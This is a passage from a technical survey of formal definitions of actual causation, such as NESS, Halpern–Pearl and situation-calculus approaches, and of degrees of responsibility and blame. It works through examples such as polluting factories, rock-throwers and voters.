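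When the two factories start together, the program works backwards from the loss of drinking water to the breakdown at time 2, which caused it. The breakdown's triggering condition was that the lake was over the threshold, which the discharge at time 1 caused. The discharge's triggering condition has two backings, because both sides of the "or" were true. One backing is $\{w_s\}$, which the speaker factory's production caused. The other is $\{w_m, t_{os}\}$, which required both the medicine factory's production and the treatment plant's failure. Both factories are therefore causes, as we would expect.

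When the factories start in sequence, the first steps are the same, but at time 1 only $w_s$ is true. Only the speaker factory caused the harm. The medicine factory's production causes a further discharge at time 2, but the lake is already over the threshold, so this discharge has no actual effect on it and the causal chain ends there.

The 2018 rules give a different result. Their preconditions cannot contain "or", so a programmer would write two discharge events, one for each factory. The medicine factory's discharge has "the lake is over the threshold" among its effects, and this holds at time 3, so the discharge counts as a cause of that condition. As Sarmiento and colleagues define the events, the breakdown recurs at every step while the lake is polluted. The 2018 trace records when a cause occurred but not which occurrence of the effect it led to, so a link to the breakdown at time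 3 is enough to make the medicine factory a cause of "the breakdown".

Two details in Sarmiento and colleagues' presentation could mislead a reader. For the version in which the factories start together, they print a single sufficient set containing both productions and the failure of the treatment plant. By their own definition this set is not minimal. It is the union of two sufficient sets:

$$\{prod_s\}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\{prod_m,\ ini_{t_{os}}\}$$

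Here $prod_s$ and $prod_m$ are the two productions, and $ini_{t_{os}}$ is the placeholder event for the treatment plant's failure. The list of causes stays the same, because an event is a cause if it belongs to at least one of the sets. But the separate sets also show who could have produced the harm without the others, which the union does not. Sarmiento and colleagues call the union the closest this case comes to a set of decisional causes. However, $\{prod_s\}$ contains only an action and fully meets their definition.

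In the paper's text, the speaker factory starts first in the sequential version, but in the facts listed in the appendix's code, the medicine factory starts first. Running that code therefore identifies the medicine factory as the cause.

### Thresholds

Bourgne describes a related case in which three factories each pour 60 litres of waste into a river that becomes toxic at more than 100 litres. No single factory's waste is enough, but any two factories' waste is, so none of the three is a cause under the but-for test. Under the NESS test, each factory is a necessary member of a sufficient pair, so all three are causes if they pour their waste at the same time. If the third factory pours its waste only after the river has become toxic, it is not a cause of the toxicity.

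In the action language, a fluent is either true or false, so a programmer would write the triggering condition as a list of alternative pairs: the first and second factories have discharged, or the first and third, or the second and third. This works for three factories, but if it took any ten of twenty factories to make the river toxic, the condition would need 184,756 alternatives.

When harm depends on a threshold, the test can also count a very small contribution as a cause. Suppose the limit is 120 litres and a fourth factory adds a single litre. Two of the large discharges plus that litre come to 121 litres, while the two alone do not exceed the limit. The fourth factory is therefore as much a cause as the others, although they discharged 180 litres between them and its litre made no difference to the result. Treating it more leniently would require a measure of degree, which the test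 does not provide.

### What the proofs cover

Sarmiento and colleagues state three theorems, one each for direct NESS-causes, NESS-causes and actual causes. Under each theorem, the logic program is sound and complete with respect to the definition, meaning that it identifies all the causes that meet the definition and no others. The theorems apply to conditions written as alternatives joined by "or", each of which consists of simple conditions joined by "and". No alternative may make another redundant, and the whole condition must be neither impossible nor trivially true.

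This kind of guarantee is valuable, and Berreby and colleagues offered none for their rules. But it establishes only that the program matches the definition, not that the definition captures causation or that a programmer has described the factories correctly.

Even the match seems to have an exception. Suppose a gas explosion requires both a broken pipe and a spark. Rosa breaks the pipe with a hammer. At the same instant, Tom drives a truck into the wall, which also breaks the pipe and makes a spark.

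1. The only backing for the explosion is the pair of conditions, the broken pipe and the spark. Both became true at the same moment.
2. Tom's crash alone makes both conditions true, so the set containing only his crash is sufficient and minimal.
3. The set containing both acts is not minimal, and Rosa's blow alone produces no spark.
4. Rosa's blow therefore belongs to no sufficient set, and by the definition it is not a cause.
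5. The program examines each condition separately. Rosa's blow made "the pipe is broken" true, so the program reports it as a cause of the explosion.

The proof wrongly assumes that an event that caused one condition must belong to the set of causes for the whole combination. This does not follow when the combination has several such sets, which Sarmiento and colleagues' proposition allows.

The program gives the better answer here. Rosa's blow and the spark were together enough to cause an explosion, and the spark would not have been enough without her blow, so she passes Wright's test as he worded it. Applying the minimality requirement to each condition separately, rather than to everything that became true at one moment, would make the definition agree with the program.

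### An act that made no difference and left no way out

The NESS test identifies the speaker factory as the cause in the sequential case, but it does not show what would have happened otherwise. The four scenario tests from the 2018 paper can show this. Here, the outcome is the breakdown of the water plant, and we assume that nobody can stop a discharge or repair the treatment plant in time.

| | Speaker factory, starting first | Medicine factory, starting second |
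|---|---|---|
| Counterfactually valid | no | no |
| Crucial | no | no |
| Breakdown extrinsically necessary | no | yes |
| Makes the breakdown necessary | yes | yes |

If we reverse the speaker factory's decision and keep the medicine factory's, the water plant still breaks down, one step later. The speaker factory's act therefore fails the test for counterfactual validity, and because cruciality implies validity, it is not crucial either. But the breakdown was not extrinsically necessary. If the speaker factory had not started production, the medicine factory could also have decided against it, and the lake would have stayed clean. Once the speaker factory had started, no one could prevent the breakdown.

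According to Berreby and colleagues, this pairing, in which an avoidable outcome becomes unavoidable, strengthens responsibility. The village's water was still safe when the speaker factory's manager made the decision, and no longer safe afterwards. The manager could still say truthfully that, given what the medicine factory did, the village would have lost its water anyway.

The medicine factory also fails the first two tests, but by the time it started production, the breakdown was certain whatever it did. The program would not test it, because the repaired trace contains no link between its production and the breakdown. Still, the tests for necessity distinguish the two factories, which the but-for test does not, and they pick out the same factory for attention as the NESS test does.

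If both factories start at the same moment, each gets the result in the speaker factory's column under the written definitions, because each turned an avoidable breakdown into a certain one and no breakdown was already on its way. The printed program would again remove both decisions at once and report that each made the difference, so it would need a way to reverse simultaneous choices separately.

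### Three switches

Order in time is harder to assess in another of Sarmiento and colleagues' examples, based on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. A person is strapped to electrodes in a circuit with a voltage source and three switches in parallel. Current flows if the source is on and at least one switch is closed. Four other people control the source and the switches, one each.

At the start, switch 1 is closed, switches 2 and 3 are open, and the source is off. At time 0, one person opens switch 1 and another closes switch 2. At time 1, a third closes switch 3 and a fourth turns on the source. At time 2, current flows through the person connected to the circuit.

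The condition for the current has two true backings at time 2, one consisting of switch 2 and the source, and the other of switch 3 and the source. The direct NESS-causes are therefore closing switch 2, closing switch 3 and turning on the source. Only turning on the source passes the but-for test. According to Sarmiento and colleagues, a definition by Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski would also include the initial closing of switch 1, which was open by the time the current flowed.

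The example also shows why the program carries causes forward in time for single conditions but not for combinations. If the source had been on from the beginning, current would have flowed throughout, first through switch 1 and then through switch 2. If the program carried causes forward for "current flows" as a whole, it would still count the closing of switch 1 as a cause at time 2.

Sarmiento and colleagues admit some doubt about whether switch 3 should count as a cause, since it closed after switch 2. They decided that this intuition confuses causation with responsibility. In their view, both switches are factual causes, and judging that the earlier closing excuses the later one is a policy choice that belongs to Wright's proximate-cause inquiry.

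### Does coming first matter to causation?

The verdict on switch 3 is defensible, but the reason given for it is too broad. In the sequential pollution case, the medicine factory is not a cause because its waste arrived later. Likewise, in Wright's own example of two fires, the fire that reaches the house first and burns it down is the only cause. If which event came first were purely a matter of policy, the causal inquiry would have to count the medicine factory and the second fire as causes too.

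The two cases differ in what had already happened when the later event occurred. The lake had already crossed the threshold when the medicine factory's waste arrived. No current was flowing when somebody closed switch 3, because the source was still off. Both switches were closed when the source came on, and in a parallel circuit the current divides between them. The switches resemble two fires that merge before they reach the house, even though one of the fires started earlier.

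Changing the order of events shows this more clearly. Suppose the source comes on and switch 2 closes at time 0, and a shock that begins at time 1 injures the person. Switch 3 closes at time 1 and carries some of the current from time 2 onward. Under the definition, closing switch 3 is one of the causes of current flowing at time 2, but not of the shock that began at time 1 or of the injury. The order of events settles this causal question without any appeal to policy.

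The definition takes order into account only through the conditions that the programmer chose to represent. Suppose the water plant has a reserve filter, so that it breaks down at time 3, when the waste of both factories is in the lake. The causes then depend on how the programmer models the same water and waste. If the model has one fluent for "the lake is over the threshold", the speaker factory made it true and the medicine factory changed nothing. If the model has a separate fluent for each factory's waste, and either is enough for a breakdown, both fluents are true at time 3 and both factories are causes.

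Which model is right depends on how the plant fails. If a sensor starts an irreversible shutdown as soon as the lake crosses the threshold, the single fluent is accurate. If the waste in the water clogs the filter, the medicine factory's share did some of the clogging and should have its own fluent. How the plant fails is a question of fact, as Wright would want, but the programmer has to answer it before the program runs. A programmer who wanted to spare the medicine factory could use a single fluent even when the facts require two.

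## Counterfactual definitions in structural models and the situation calculus

The NESS test replaces the but-for comparison with a search for sufficient sets. The main alternatives keep the comparison but change what is held fixed. The best known is a definition that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2001 and revised in 2005. Halpern (2015) simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, and most of the researchers discussed below use this version.

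### The three conditions

The definition uses structural causal models, like the one for the unwatered flowers. Factors outside the model fix the values of some variables, and a full set of these values is called a context. The equations then determine all the other variables. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation and leaving the other equations unchanged, so it affects only variables that depend on that one, directly or indirectly.

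Let $\vec X=\vec x$ be the candidate cause, which may combine several variables, and let φ be the outcome. In a given model and context, $\vec X=\vec x$ is an actual cause of φ if it meets these conditions:

1. **AC1.** $\vec X=\vec x$ and φ are both true.
2. **AC2.** There is a set $\vec W$ of other variables, with actual values $\vec w$, such that φ fails if we change $\vec X$ to some other value and hold $\vec W$ at $\vec w$.
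3. **AC3.** No smaller part of $\vec X=\vec x$ meets the first two conditions.

If $\vec W$ is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so any single variable that passes it is a cause. AC2 is weaker than the but-for test because it lets us hold other variables fixed, but only at their actual values. AC3 excludes causes with unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause. When a cause combines several variables, Halpern calls each of them part of a cause.

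### Suzy and Billy

In the standard test case, a simple preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's rock would have shattered it if hers had not.

Let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH be 1 if their rocks hit the intact bottle, and BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. The context settles who throws, and the other equations are:

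$$SH=ST\qquad BH=BT\wedge\neg SH\qquad BS=SH\vee BH$$

| | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, and BH stays at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, as the second row shows. In the third row we hold BH at its actual value of 0, and the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw does not qualify by the same method, because removing it would save the bottle only if we held SH at 0, and SH was actually 1.

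Halpern justifies freezing variables only at their actual values by appealing to how we argue about such cases. We explain that Suzy's throw broke the bottle by pointing out that her rock hit it and Billy's did not. The model needs SH and BH to represent this difference, because with only the equation $BS=ST\vee BT$, the two throwers would be interchangeable.

When two events are each sufficient for an outcome, the definition treats them together as the cause and each as only part of a cause. Suppose an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest, lightning strikes a tree, and either is enough to burn the forest down. Removing only one of them would not prevent the fire, whatever we freeze, so neither is a cause by itself. Halpern sees some advantage in this, because it distinguishes this fire from one that needed both, in which each would be a cause by itself.

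The 2001 and 2005 versions count the match and the lightning as separate causes, because they also allow other variables to take values they did not have, such as "no lightning". In an example by Hopkins and Pearl, one man loads a gun that nobody fires, and a prisoner dies because somebody else shoots him. The 2001 version wrongly counts loading the unfired gun as a cause, since it lets us suppose that someone fired it and that the actual killer did not shoot. The 2005 version added a condition to exclude this answer, but the modified version excludes it without one. Halpern proves that whatever is part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under both earlier ones.

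### How hard the definitions are to compute

Applying the but-for test to one act means solving the equations once for each alternative value. AC2 also requires searching for a suitable set of variables to hold fixed, and with 20 other variables there are over a million sets to try.

| Version | Values that other variables may take | Complexity of checking a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | any, with a safeguard | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
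| 2005 | any, with a stricter safeguard | $D_2^P$-complete |
| 2015 | actual values only | $D_1^P$-complete |

A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one may take very long. AC2 in the modified version is such a problem, because given a set of variables to freeze and an alternative value, we only have to solve the equations. For AC3, we can instead quickly check a proposed refutation, since one smaller cause is enough to refute it. A $D_1^P$ problem combines one question of each kind. The classes in the first two rows are believed to be harder, because the safeguards require checking every proposed solution against many combinations of values.

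Halpern credits the complexity result for the 2005 version to *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014). When a candidate cause has a single variable, AC3 holds automatically, and checking causality under the modified definition is NP-complete. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) notes that Halpern's proof relates AC2 to satisfiability, which has good solvers, but does not specify an encoding. These are worst-case complexity results, so small models may still be easy to check.

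### Interventions that break the model's own laws

In the third row of the rock-throwing table, Billy throws accurately, no other rock reaches the bottle, and his rock still does not hit it. This contradicts the equation for BH, so the definition compares what happened with a course of events that the model rules out.

The comparison gives the right answer here, but not in another of Halpern's examples. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The man survives. The assassin would not have added the poison without the antidote, so most people would deny that the antidote saved him. But if we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the man dies. All three versions therefore count the antidote as a cause of his survival.

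Halpern accepts that this is unreasonable and replies with the normality ranking that he and Hitchcock developed. The ranking allows comparisons only with worlds at least as normal as the actual one. A world in which the assassin adds poison without the antidote contradicts the story, so it is less normal, and the antidote is no longer a cause.

However, applying this reply consistently threatens the verdict that Suzy's throw was a cause. Under the modified definition, her throw counts as a cause only because of the world in which Billy's accurate throw inexplicably misses. If breaking the model's laws makes a world less normal, that world is excluded too. To keep both verdicts, a programmer would have to rank the unexplained miss as normal and the unexplained poisoning as abnormal. The 2005 version can avoid this by using a world in which neither child throws. Restricting comparisons to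 actual values therefore simplified the definition but made it harder to combine with normality.

### Verdicts that depend on the choice of variables

Suppose we add a variable B to the forest fire, meaning that the match started the fire without lightning:

$$B=\neg L\wedge MD\qquad FF=L\vee B$$

L stands for lightning, MD for the dropped match and FF for the forest fire. Adding a variable B for "match without lightning" does not change the circumstances in which the forest burns. But if we hold B at its actual value of 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire. The lightning therefore becomes a cause by itself, and the match is no longer part of any cause. If we instead added a variable for "lightning without a match", the match would be a cause by itself and the lightning would not be part of one.

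Halpern considers this an advantage, because the variables show what the modeller cares about. That defence is reasonable for explaining a fire but much less convincing for judging an arsonist, since the modeller could clear him without stating anything false about when forests burn.

The range of values a variable can take may also affect what counts as a cause. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified version, only A is a cause. Under the earlier versions, B is also a cause if A could have dumped between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if A's only options were 0 and 100.

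Halpern (2014) argues in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* that disputed examples often leave out part of the story. In each of the five he discusses, the simple model fits two stories whose causes we judge differently. A more careful model, usually with extra variables for the mechanism, distinguishes the stories. But he proves that adding variables can switch a verdict between "cause" and "not a cause" infinitely often, even if every addition preserves the relations among the existing variables. Under suitable assumptions about normality, an addition can still turn a cause into a non-cause, but no later addition can turn it back.

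This limits the instability but gives a programmer no rule for when to stop adding variables. Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, object that variables recording whose act achieved the outcome seem to write the causal answer into the model. The action-language version of NESS has a related weakness, since its verdict on the two factories depended on whether the lake had one fluent or two. In an action language, however, the simulation determines which factory's waste arrived first, so the programmer does not need to write an equation for it.

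### Time and change

Berreby and colleagues complained in 2015 that structural models do not separate conditions from changes. In Liu and Belle's example, a robot can drop a vase only if it has picked the vase up, but picking it up does not cause the robot to drop it. An equation for dropping has to express this dependence, although equations in these models are supposed to express causal influence.

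Halpern replies that a modeller can index each variable by time, as in "the bottle is shattered at time 3", without changing anything essential in the analysis of the rocks. The context can also determine who hits first, so the modeller need not build the order into the equations. This works, but modelling 50 fluents over 100 steps would take 5,000 variables, plus equations to make the fluents persist. An action language handles persistence with a single rule.

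A more ambitious reply, *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025), separates the definition from structural models. A is a cause of B if both are true and there is some true statement C such that, if A were false and C still true, B would be false. A must also be minimal. The definition works in any logic with counterfactuals, so causes and effects may include disjunctions and statements about beliefs or time. Halpern and Pass prove that it agrees with the modified definition in structural models if C can only list the actual values of variables.

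The choice of C needs care. If C could be any true statement, we could choose "A is true or B is false", which is true because A is true. If A were false, C would require B to be false. Every true statement would then meet the main condition for causing every other.

The general definition also does not settle what would have happened. Suppose Bob runs away from a bomb that he could defuse by entering a 100-digit code. Under the modified definition, his running away causes the explosion, because some code would have stopped it. Under the general definition, with C restricted to values of variables, the verdict depends on what he would have entered if he had stayed, which is more sensible if he does not know the code. But the definition also allows backtracking, reasoning from a changed event to changes in its own causes. If the nearest world in which Billy does not throw is one in which Suzy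 does not throw either, Billy's throw becomes a cause of the bottle breaking. Anyone applying the definition must decide which worlds are nearest, or hold the context fixed to rule out backtracking.

### NESS inside structural models

Sander Beckers takes a position between the two families by defining NESS in structural causal models. A set of actual values is sufficient for an effect if the effect's equation guarantees the effect whatever values the other variables take. A member without which the set would not be sufficient is a direct cause, and direct causes form chains.

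In the rock-throwing example, ST = 1 is sufficient for SH = 1, which is sufficient for BS = 1, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw could shatter the bottle only through BH = 1, which never happened, so it is not a cause. This analysis doesn't require imagining an accurate throw that misses. In the forest fire example, the match and the lightning are each sufficient for the fire, so each is a cause by itself.

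Beckers later added a counterfactual condition, requiring the candidate cause to have an alternative that would not have produced the effect in the same way. His approach combines Wright's sufficient sets with a comparison of alternatives and avoids interventions that contradict the equations. Since it still uses structural models, the choice of variables remains a problem.

### Causes in a sequence of actions

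Other researchers define causation in the situation calculus, a logical language for actions and change. Like the action languages, it specifies each action's preconditions and how actions change fluents. A situation is a possible history of the actions performed since the start.

Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski published their definition of an achievement cause in 2018. It applies to a sequence of actions after which some effect is true, although it was false at the start. As Liu and Belle restate it, the method is:

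1. Find the action that made the effect true for the last time, so that it stayed true afterwards. This is the direct cause.
2. Work out what had to be true just before that action for it to be possible and to have this effect. Logicians call this step regression.
3. Treat that condition as a new effect and repeat the search among the earlier actions.
4. Stop when the condition was already true at the start.

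In one of Liu and Belle's examples, a robot picks up a fragile object C, drops it and then picks up D. The effect is "C is broken or the robot is holding D". Dropping C is the direct cause. Picking up C is an indirect cause, because the robot must be holding C to drop it. Picking up D is not a cause, because the effect was already true. The method identifies these causes correctly, unlike the but-for test.

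Its reliance on order can also mislead. Suppose switches 2 and 3 are open and wired in parallel. One person closes switch 2, another then closes switch 3, and a third turns on the power. Turning on the power directly causes the current, but this requires switch 2 or switch 3 to be closed already. Closing switch 2 met that condition first, so closing switch 3 does not count as a cause, although half the current may flow through it. Sarmiento and colleagues count both closings as causes because they trace each side of an "or" separately.

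Liu and Belle wanted a simpler counterfactual definition. They define the cause as the shortest opening part of the action sequence that meets two conditions. The effect must be true from the end of that part onwards, and it must be false if we delete that part and skip any later actions that are then impossible. If the robot picks up C and then D, and the effect is that it is holding at least one object, the opening part has to include both actions, because the second would still produce the effect without the first. Liu and Belle admit that some readers will find this counterintuitive, and compare it with the joint cause in the forest fire.

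They prove that every achievement cause in Batusov and Soutchanski's sense lies within this opening part. The effect must be true from the end of the part onwards, so the part must contain the action that finally made it true. The result is limited because the opening part contains everything done up to a certain moment. If the robot picks up D before it picks up and drops C, then picking up D is part of the cause of C being broken. The definition is therefore a poor basis for blame, because assigning blame requires leaving out irrelevant acts.

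Liu and Belle also state that a program can find the opening part quickly with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the sequence, but this can fail. Suppose Ana smashes a vase, Ben closes a shutter in front of it, and Carl throws a stone that would have broken the vase if the shutter had been open. Deleting Ana's act alone leaves the vase intact, so her act is the right answer. Deleting both Ana's and Ben's acts leaves only Carl's throw, which breaks the vase. A search that starts with the first two acts rejects them, moves on to longer parts and returns all three. Checking every opening part in order avoids the mistake but takes longer.

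### Uncertain outcomes and continuous change

The definitions above assume that each action has one possible outcome. Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025) drop this assumption in *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*. An agent chooses an action, and the environment then determines which of the action's possible outcomes occurs. In their example, a robot that moves to a risky location may or may not become vulnerable to interference.

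Suppose the robot moves to one risky location and then to another, and is vulnerable at the end. If we do not know the outcome of either move, there are three possible histories. The first move made it vulnerable in two of them, and the second did so in the third. Each move therefore *possibly* caused the vulnerability, but neither *certainly* did. Earlier work from 2024 established such results by examining every history, but ten moves with two outcomes each give 1,024 histories. Khan and colleagues prove properties that extend regression to these two notions, so that a program can reason backwards instead of listing the histories.

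This distinction helps assign responsibility because it separates uncertainty about what happened from disagreement about what causation is. Scenario tests that vary only agents' choices do not represent the distinction.

Continuous change raises another difficulty. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, use the example of a nuclear power plant whose core starts at −50 degrees. Suppose a pipe ruptures at second 0 and the core begins to warm by 35 degrees a second. At second 10, when the core has reached 300 degrees, the cooling system also fails and the rate rises to 100. The core passes 1,000 degrees at second 17, when nobody is acting. If a technician measures the radiation at second 18, a method that checks the temperature only after each action would identify the measurement as the direct cause.

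Khan, Mehmood and Zilles give two definitions for such cases and prove them equivalent. One is foundational, while the other identifies causes by their contributions to the effect. The second also supports a modified but-for test, in which the effect disappears if we remove the cause together with the actions it preempted. The results cover only direct causes and effects on single fluents, and do not yet extend back to whoever made the direct cause possible.

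### Comparing the verdicts

The table compares three simple cases: a harm that needs two acts, a harm that one act produces before another can, and a harm that two sufficient acts produce together. Verdicts marked "published" are given in a paper for a case of this type, and those marked "derived" come from applying the definition here.

| Definition | Both acts needed | One act takes effect first | Each enough, taking effect together |
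|---|---|---|---|
| Causal trace of the 2018 model | both (derived) | sometimes both (derived) | both (derived) |
| NESS in an action language | both (derived) | first act (published) | both (published) |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | both (published) | first act, if the model includes the mechanism (published) | the pair, with each act a part (published) |
| Beckers's NESS | both (derived) | first act (derived) | both (derived) |
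| Batusov and Soutchanski | both (derived) | first act (published) | not covered, since actions occur one at a time (published) |
| Liu and Belle | both (published) | both (published) | not covered, for the same reason (derived) |

If we count parts of causes as causes, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition and both versions of NESS give the same verdicts in all three columns.

### When the modified test and NESS agree

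Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, prove a correspondence while developing an auditing system for groups of artificial agents. It covers monotone models, in which changing a variable from 0 to 1 never changes another from 1 to 0. In such a model, more harmful acts can never reduce the harm. The proof has three steps:

1. In a monotone model, removing an act can only lower other variables. Freezing some of them at their actual values can only keep the harm in place, so it never helps AC2. We can leave $\vec W$ empty.
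2. A set of acts then meets AC2 exactly when removing it breaks every minimal sufficient set. A cause is a smallest set that does so.
3. Every member of a minimal sufficient set belongs to at least one such cause, and nothing else does. The parts of causes are therefore exactly the NESS causes.

Bourgne's example of three factories illustrates this. Any two of them are enough to make the river toxic, so the minimal sufficient sets are the three possible pairs. Removing one factory leaves a sufficient pair, but removing any two leaves none. Under the modified definition, each pair is a cause and each factory is only part of a cause, while under NESS each factory is a cause.

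The restriction to monotone models excludes the equations that gave the right answer in the rock-throwing example, because Suzy's hit changes BH from 1 to 0. The simpler model with $BS=ST\vee BT$ is monotone, but in it both tests wrongly include Billy's throw. Du and Chen avoid this by removing preempted acts before they apply the modified test. They require an unbroken path from each act to the harm, much as an event-based account does. They also represent an omission by a variable that is 1 when somebody failed to act, because raising a variable for the rescue itself would reduce the harm. The theorem therefore shows that the tests agree once preempted acts have been excluded by other means, and it provides no independent evidence about how to identify those acts.

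The agreement also covers only which acts belong to some cause, not how much each contributed. The modified definition therefore shares a weakness of NESS, which counted the fourth factory's single litre as a cause. Removing that litre together with one large discharge brings the river back within its limit, while removing either alone does not, so the litre is part of a cause under the modified definition too.

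## From causation to degrees of responsibility and blame

In the river case, the fourth factory's single litre was a cause of the toxicity in the same sense as the 60 litres from each of the others. To tell them apart, we need to measure degrees of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure that computer scientists and psychologists have since used.

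### How far an act was from being decisive

An act is decisive if it passes the but-for test. If an act is a cause but not decisive, we can ask how many other facts would have had to be different to make it decisive. With k as the smallest such number, the definition is:

$$\text{degree of responsibility}=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

An act that is not a cause has degree 0.

Suppose eleven people vote and Mr B wins 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result, but if five had voted for his opponent, the result would have been 6–5 and each of his remaining supporters would have been decisive. So k, the smallest number of other votes that must change to make a voter decisive, is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 1/6.

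| Result | Changes needed (k) | Degree of each supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| 7–4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 1001–0 | 500 | 1/501 |

The degrees need not add up to 1. They total 11/6 in the 11–0 vote and 6 in the 6–5 vote, so the formula does not divide a fixed amount of responsibility among the voters.

Chockler and Halpern use the 2001 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, which lets other variables take values they did not have, and k is the number of those changes. Under the modified version, we can get the same figures for these votes by dividing 1 by the number of acts in the smallest cause that includes a given act. In the 11–0 vote, any six votes together form a cause.

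Preemption is less straightforward because the degree of responsibility depends on which scenarios we allow. When Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's arrives, her throw is decisive if we hold fixed that his rock did not hit. This changes no actual values, so k is 0 and her degree is 1. But it requires imagining that Billy's rock misses for no reason when Suzy does not throw. If we rule that out, we have to suppose that Billy did not throw, which is one change, so her degree falls to 1/2.

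### When contributions differ in size

The formula does not yet distinguish the factory that discharged one litre of waste from the three that discharged 60 litres each. The river becomes toxic at more than 120 litres, so stopping any one factory leaves it toxic. But each factory becomes decisive if we first stop one of the others that discharged 60 litres, so all four have a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

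For such cases Chockler and Halpern suggest giving each act a weight:

$$\frac{w(\text{act})}{w(\text{act})+w(\text{changes})}$$

The second term in the denominator is the smallest total weight of the changes that make the act decisive. The litre is decisive only if we stop a large factory, so its degree is 1/(1 + 60), or about 0.02. A large factory is decisive if we stop just the litre, so its degree is 60/(60 + 1), or about 0.98.

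Their example does not work as they describe it. One person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can hold only 999 pounds, so it collapses. They give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2, then introduce weights so that the first person can be given more. But the porch would have held if either person had stayed away, so the weighted and unweighted formulas both give each person degree 1. The example would work if the porch could hold less than 100 pounds, in which case the weighted degrees would be 0.9 and 0.1. Weights therefore distinguish large contributions from small ones only when the harm had more than one sufficient cause.

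### Blame as expected responsibility

The degree of responsibility depends on what actually happened, whether or not the agent could have known it. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that the agent should have expected, given her beliefs before she acted:

$$\text{blame}=\sum_i \Pr(s_i)\times d(s_i)$$

Each $s_i$ is a situation that she considered possible, and $d(s_i)$ is the degree of responsibility that her act would have in it.

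In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle contains a live bullet and the other nine contain blanks, and none of the marksmen knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have degree 0. Each of them thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the live bullet is his, so each has degree of blame 1/10.

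The two measures can differ completely. A marksman who killed the prisoner has no blame if he was certain that he had a blank, while one who fired a blank has full blame if he was certain that he had the live bullet.

An agent's actual beliefs are not always the right ones for measuring blame. Suppose a doctor who has not read the published warnings prescribes a drug that kills patients with high blood pressure. His blame is 0 relative to what he believed. A lawyer would argue that he should have known about the danger and measured the patient's blood pressure, and his blame is high relative to the beliefs he would then have had. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so somebody has to choose one before applying it.

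Blame also depends on when it is assessed. Suppose that spraying a field with insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and that a cold costs him $300. Before anyone falls ill, the expected cost of spraying is $30. Once the neighbour has a cold, the odds are two to one that he would have caught it anyway. Chockler and Halpern therefore put the sprayer's blame at 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

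### Degrees and scenario tests

Berreby and colleagues assign no numbers to their four scenario tests, which indicate only whether responsibility tends to rise or fall. In simple cases, an affector is counterfactually valid exactly when its degree of responsibility is 1, because both require that the outcome would not occur if we reversed only that choice.

The two approaches also make different distinctions. A single vote fails the test for counterfactual validity in both a 7–4 and an 11–0 result, but its numerical degree is 1/2 in the first and 1/6 in the second. Only cruciality separates two versions of a case in which Marco shot a man dead. Marco's degree is 1 both if nobody else could have killed the man and if Nico stood ready and then put his gun away.

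### Active responsibility

Berreby and colleagues also use their tests to reproduce a definition from Lorini, Longin and Mayor (2014), *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution*. It belongs to STIT logic, a logic of agency whose name is short for "seeing to it that". An agent is actively causally responsible for an outcome if she sees to it that the outcome occurs and the outcome was not inevitable whatever everyone did. Without the scenario, the rule is:

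```
loriniACR(R,I,T,U) :- necessary(R,inc,I,T,U),
                      notNecessary(R,exc,I,T,U), auto(U).
```

R is the causal relation, I is the affector, T is its time and U is the outcome. The first condition is elicited necessity and the second is the absence of extrinsic necessity. Together they require the affector to have made an avoidable outcome certain.

This can give very different results from the numerical degree. Suppose the eleven people vote one at a time, since the 2018 program allows only one choice at each moment. Mr B's victory becomes certain when he receives his sixth vote, so the person who cast that vote is the only one actively responsible, whether the final result is 11–0 or 6–5. Under the numerical degree, each of his supporters has a responsibility of 1/6 in the first case and 1 in the second.

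If the voters all vote at once, nobody is actively responsible, even in a 6–5 vote, because no single vote guarantees the result. When Karim and Lena fire at the same instant, each shot guarantees the death and nothing made it inevitable beforehand, so both are actively responsible, although each has a numerical degree of responsibility of only 1/2.

The definition works better for the shooters than for the voters. Lena's shot seems a poor reason to halve Karim's responsibility for a killing that he made certain. But her place in the queue seems an equally poor reason to give the sixth of eleven willing voters all the responsibility.

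### Cost and intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, begin with the alternatives open to the agent. They object that STIT logic and the 2015 program by Berreby and colleagues cannot express counterfactuals. The 2018 scenario tests partly fill this gap.

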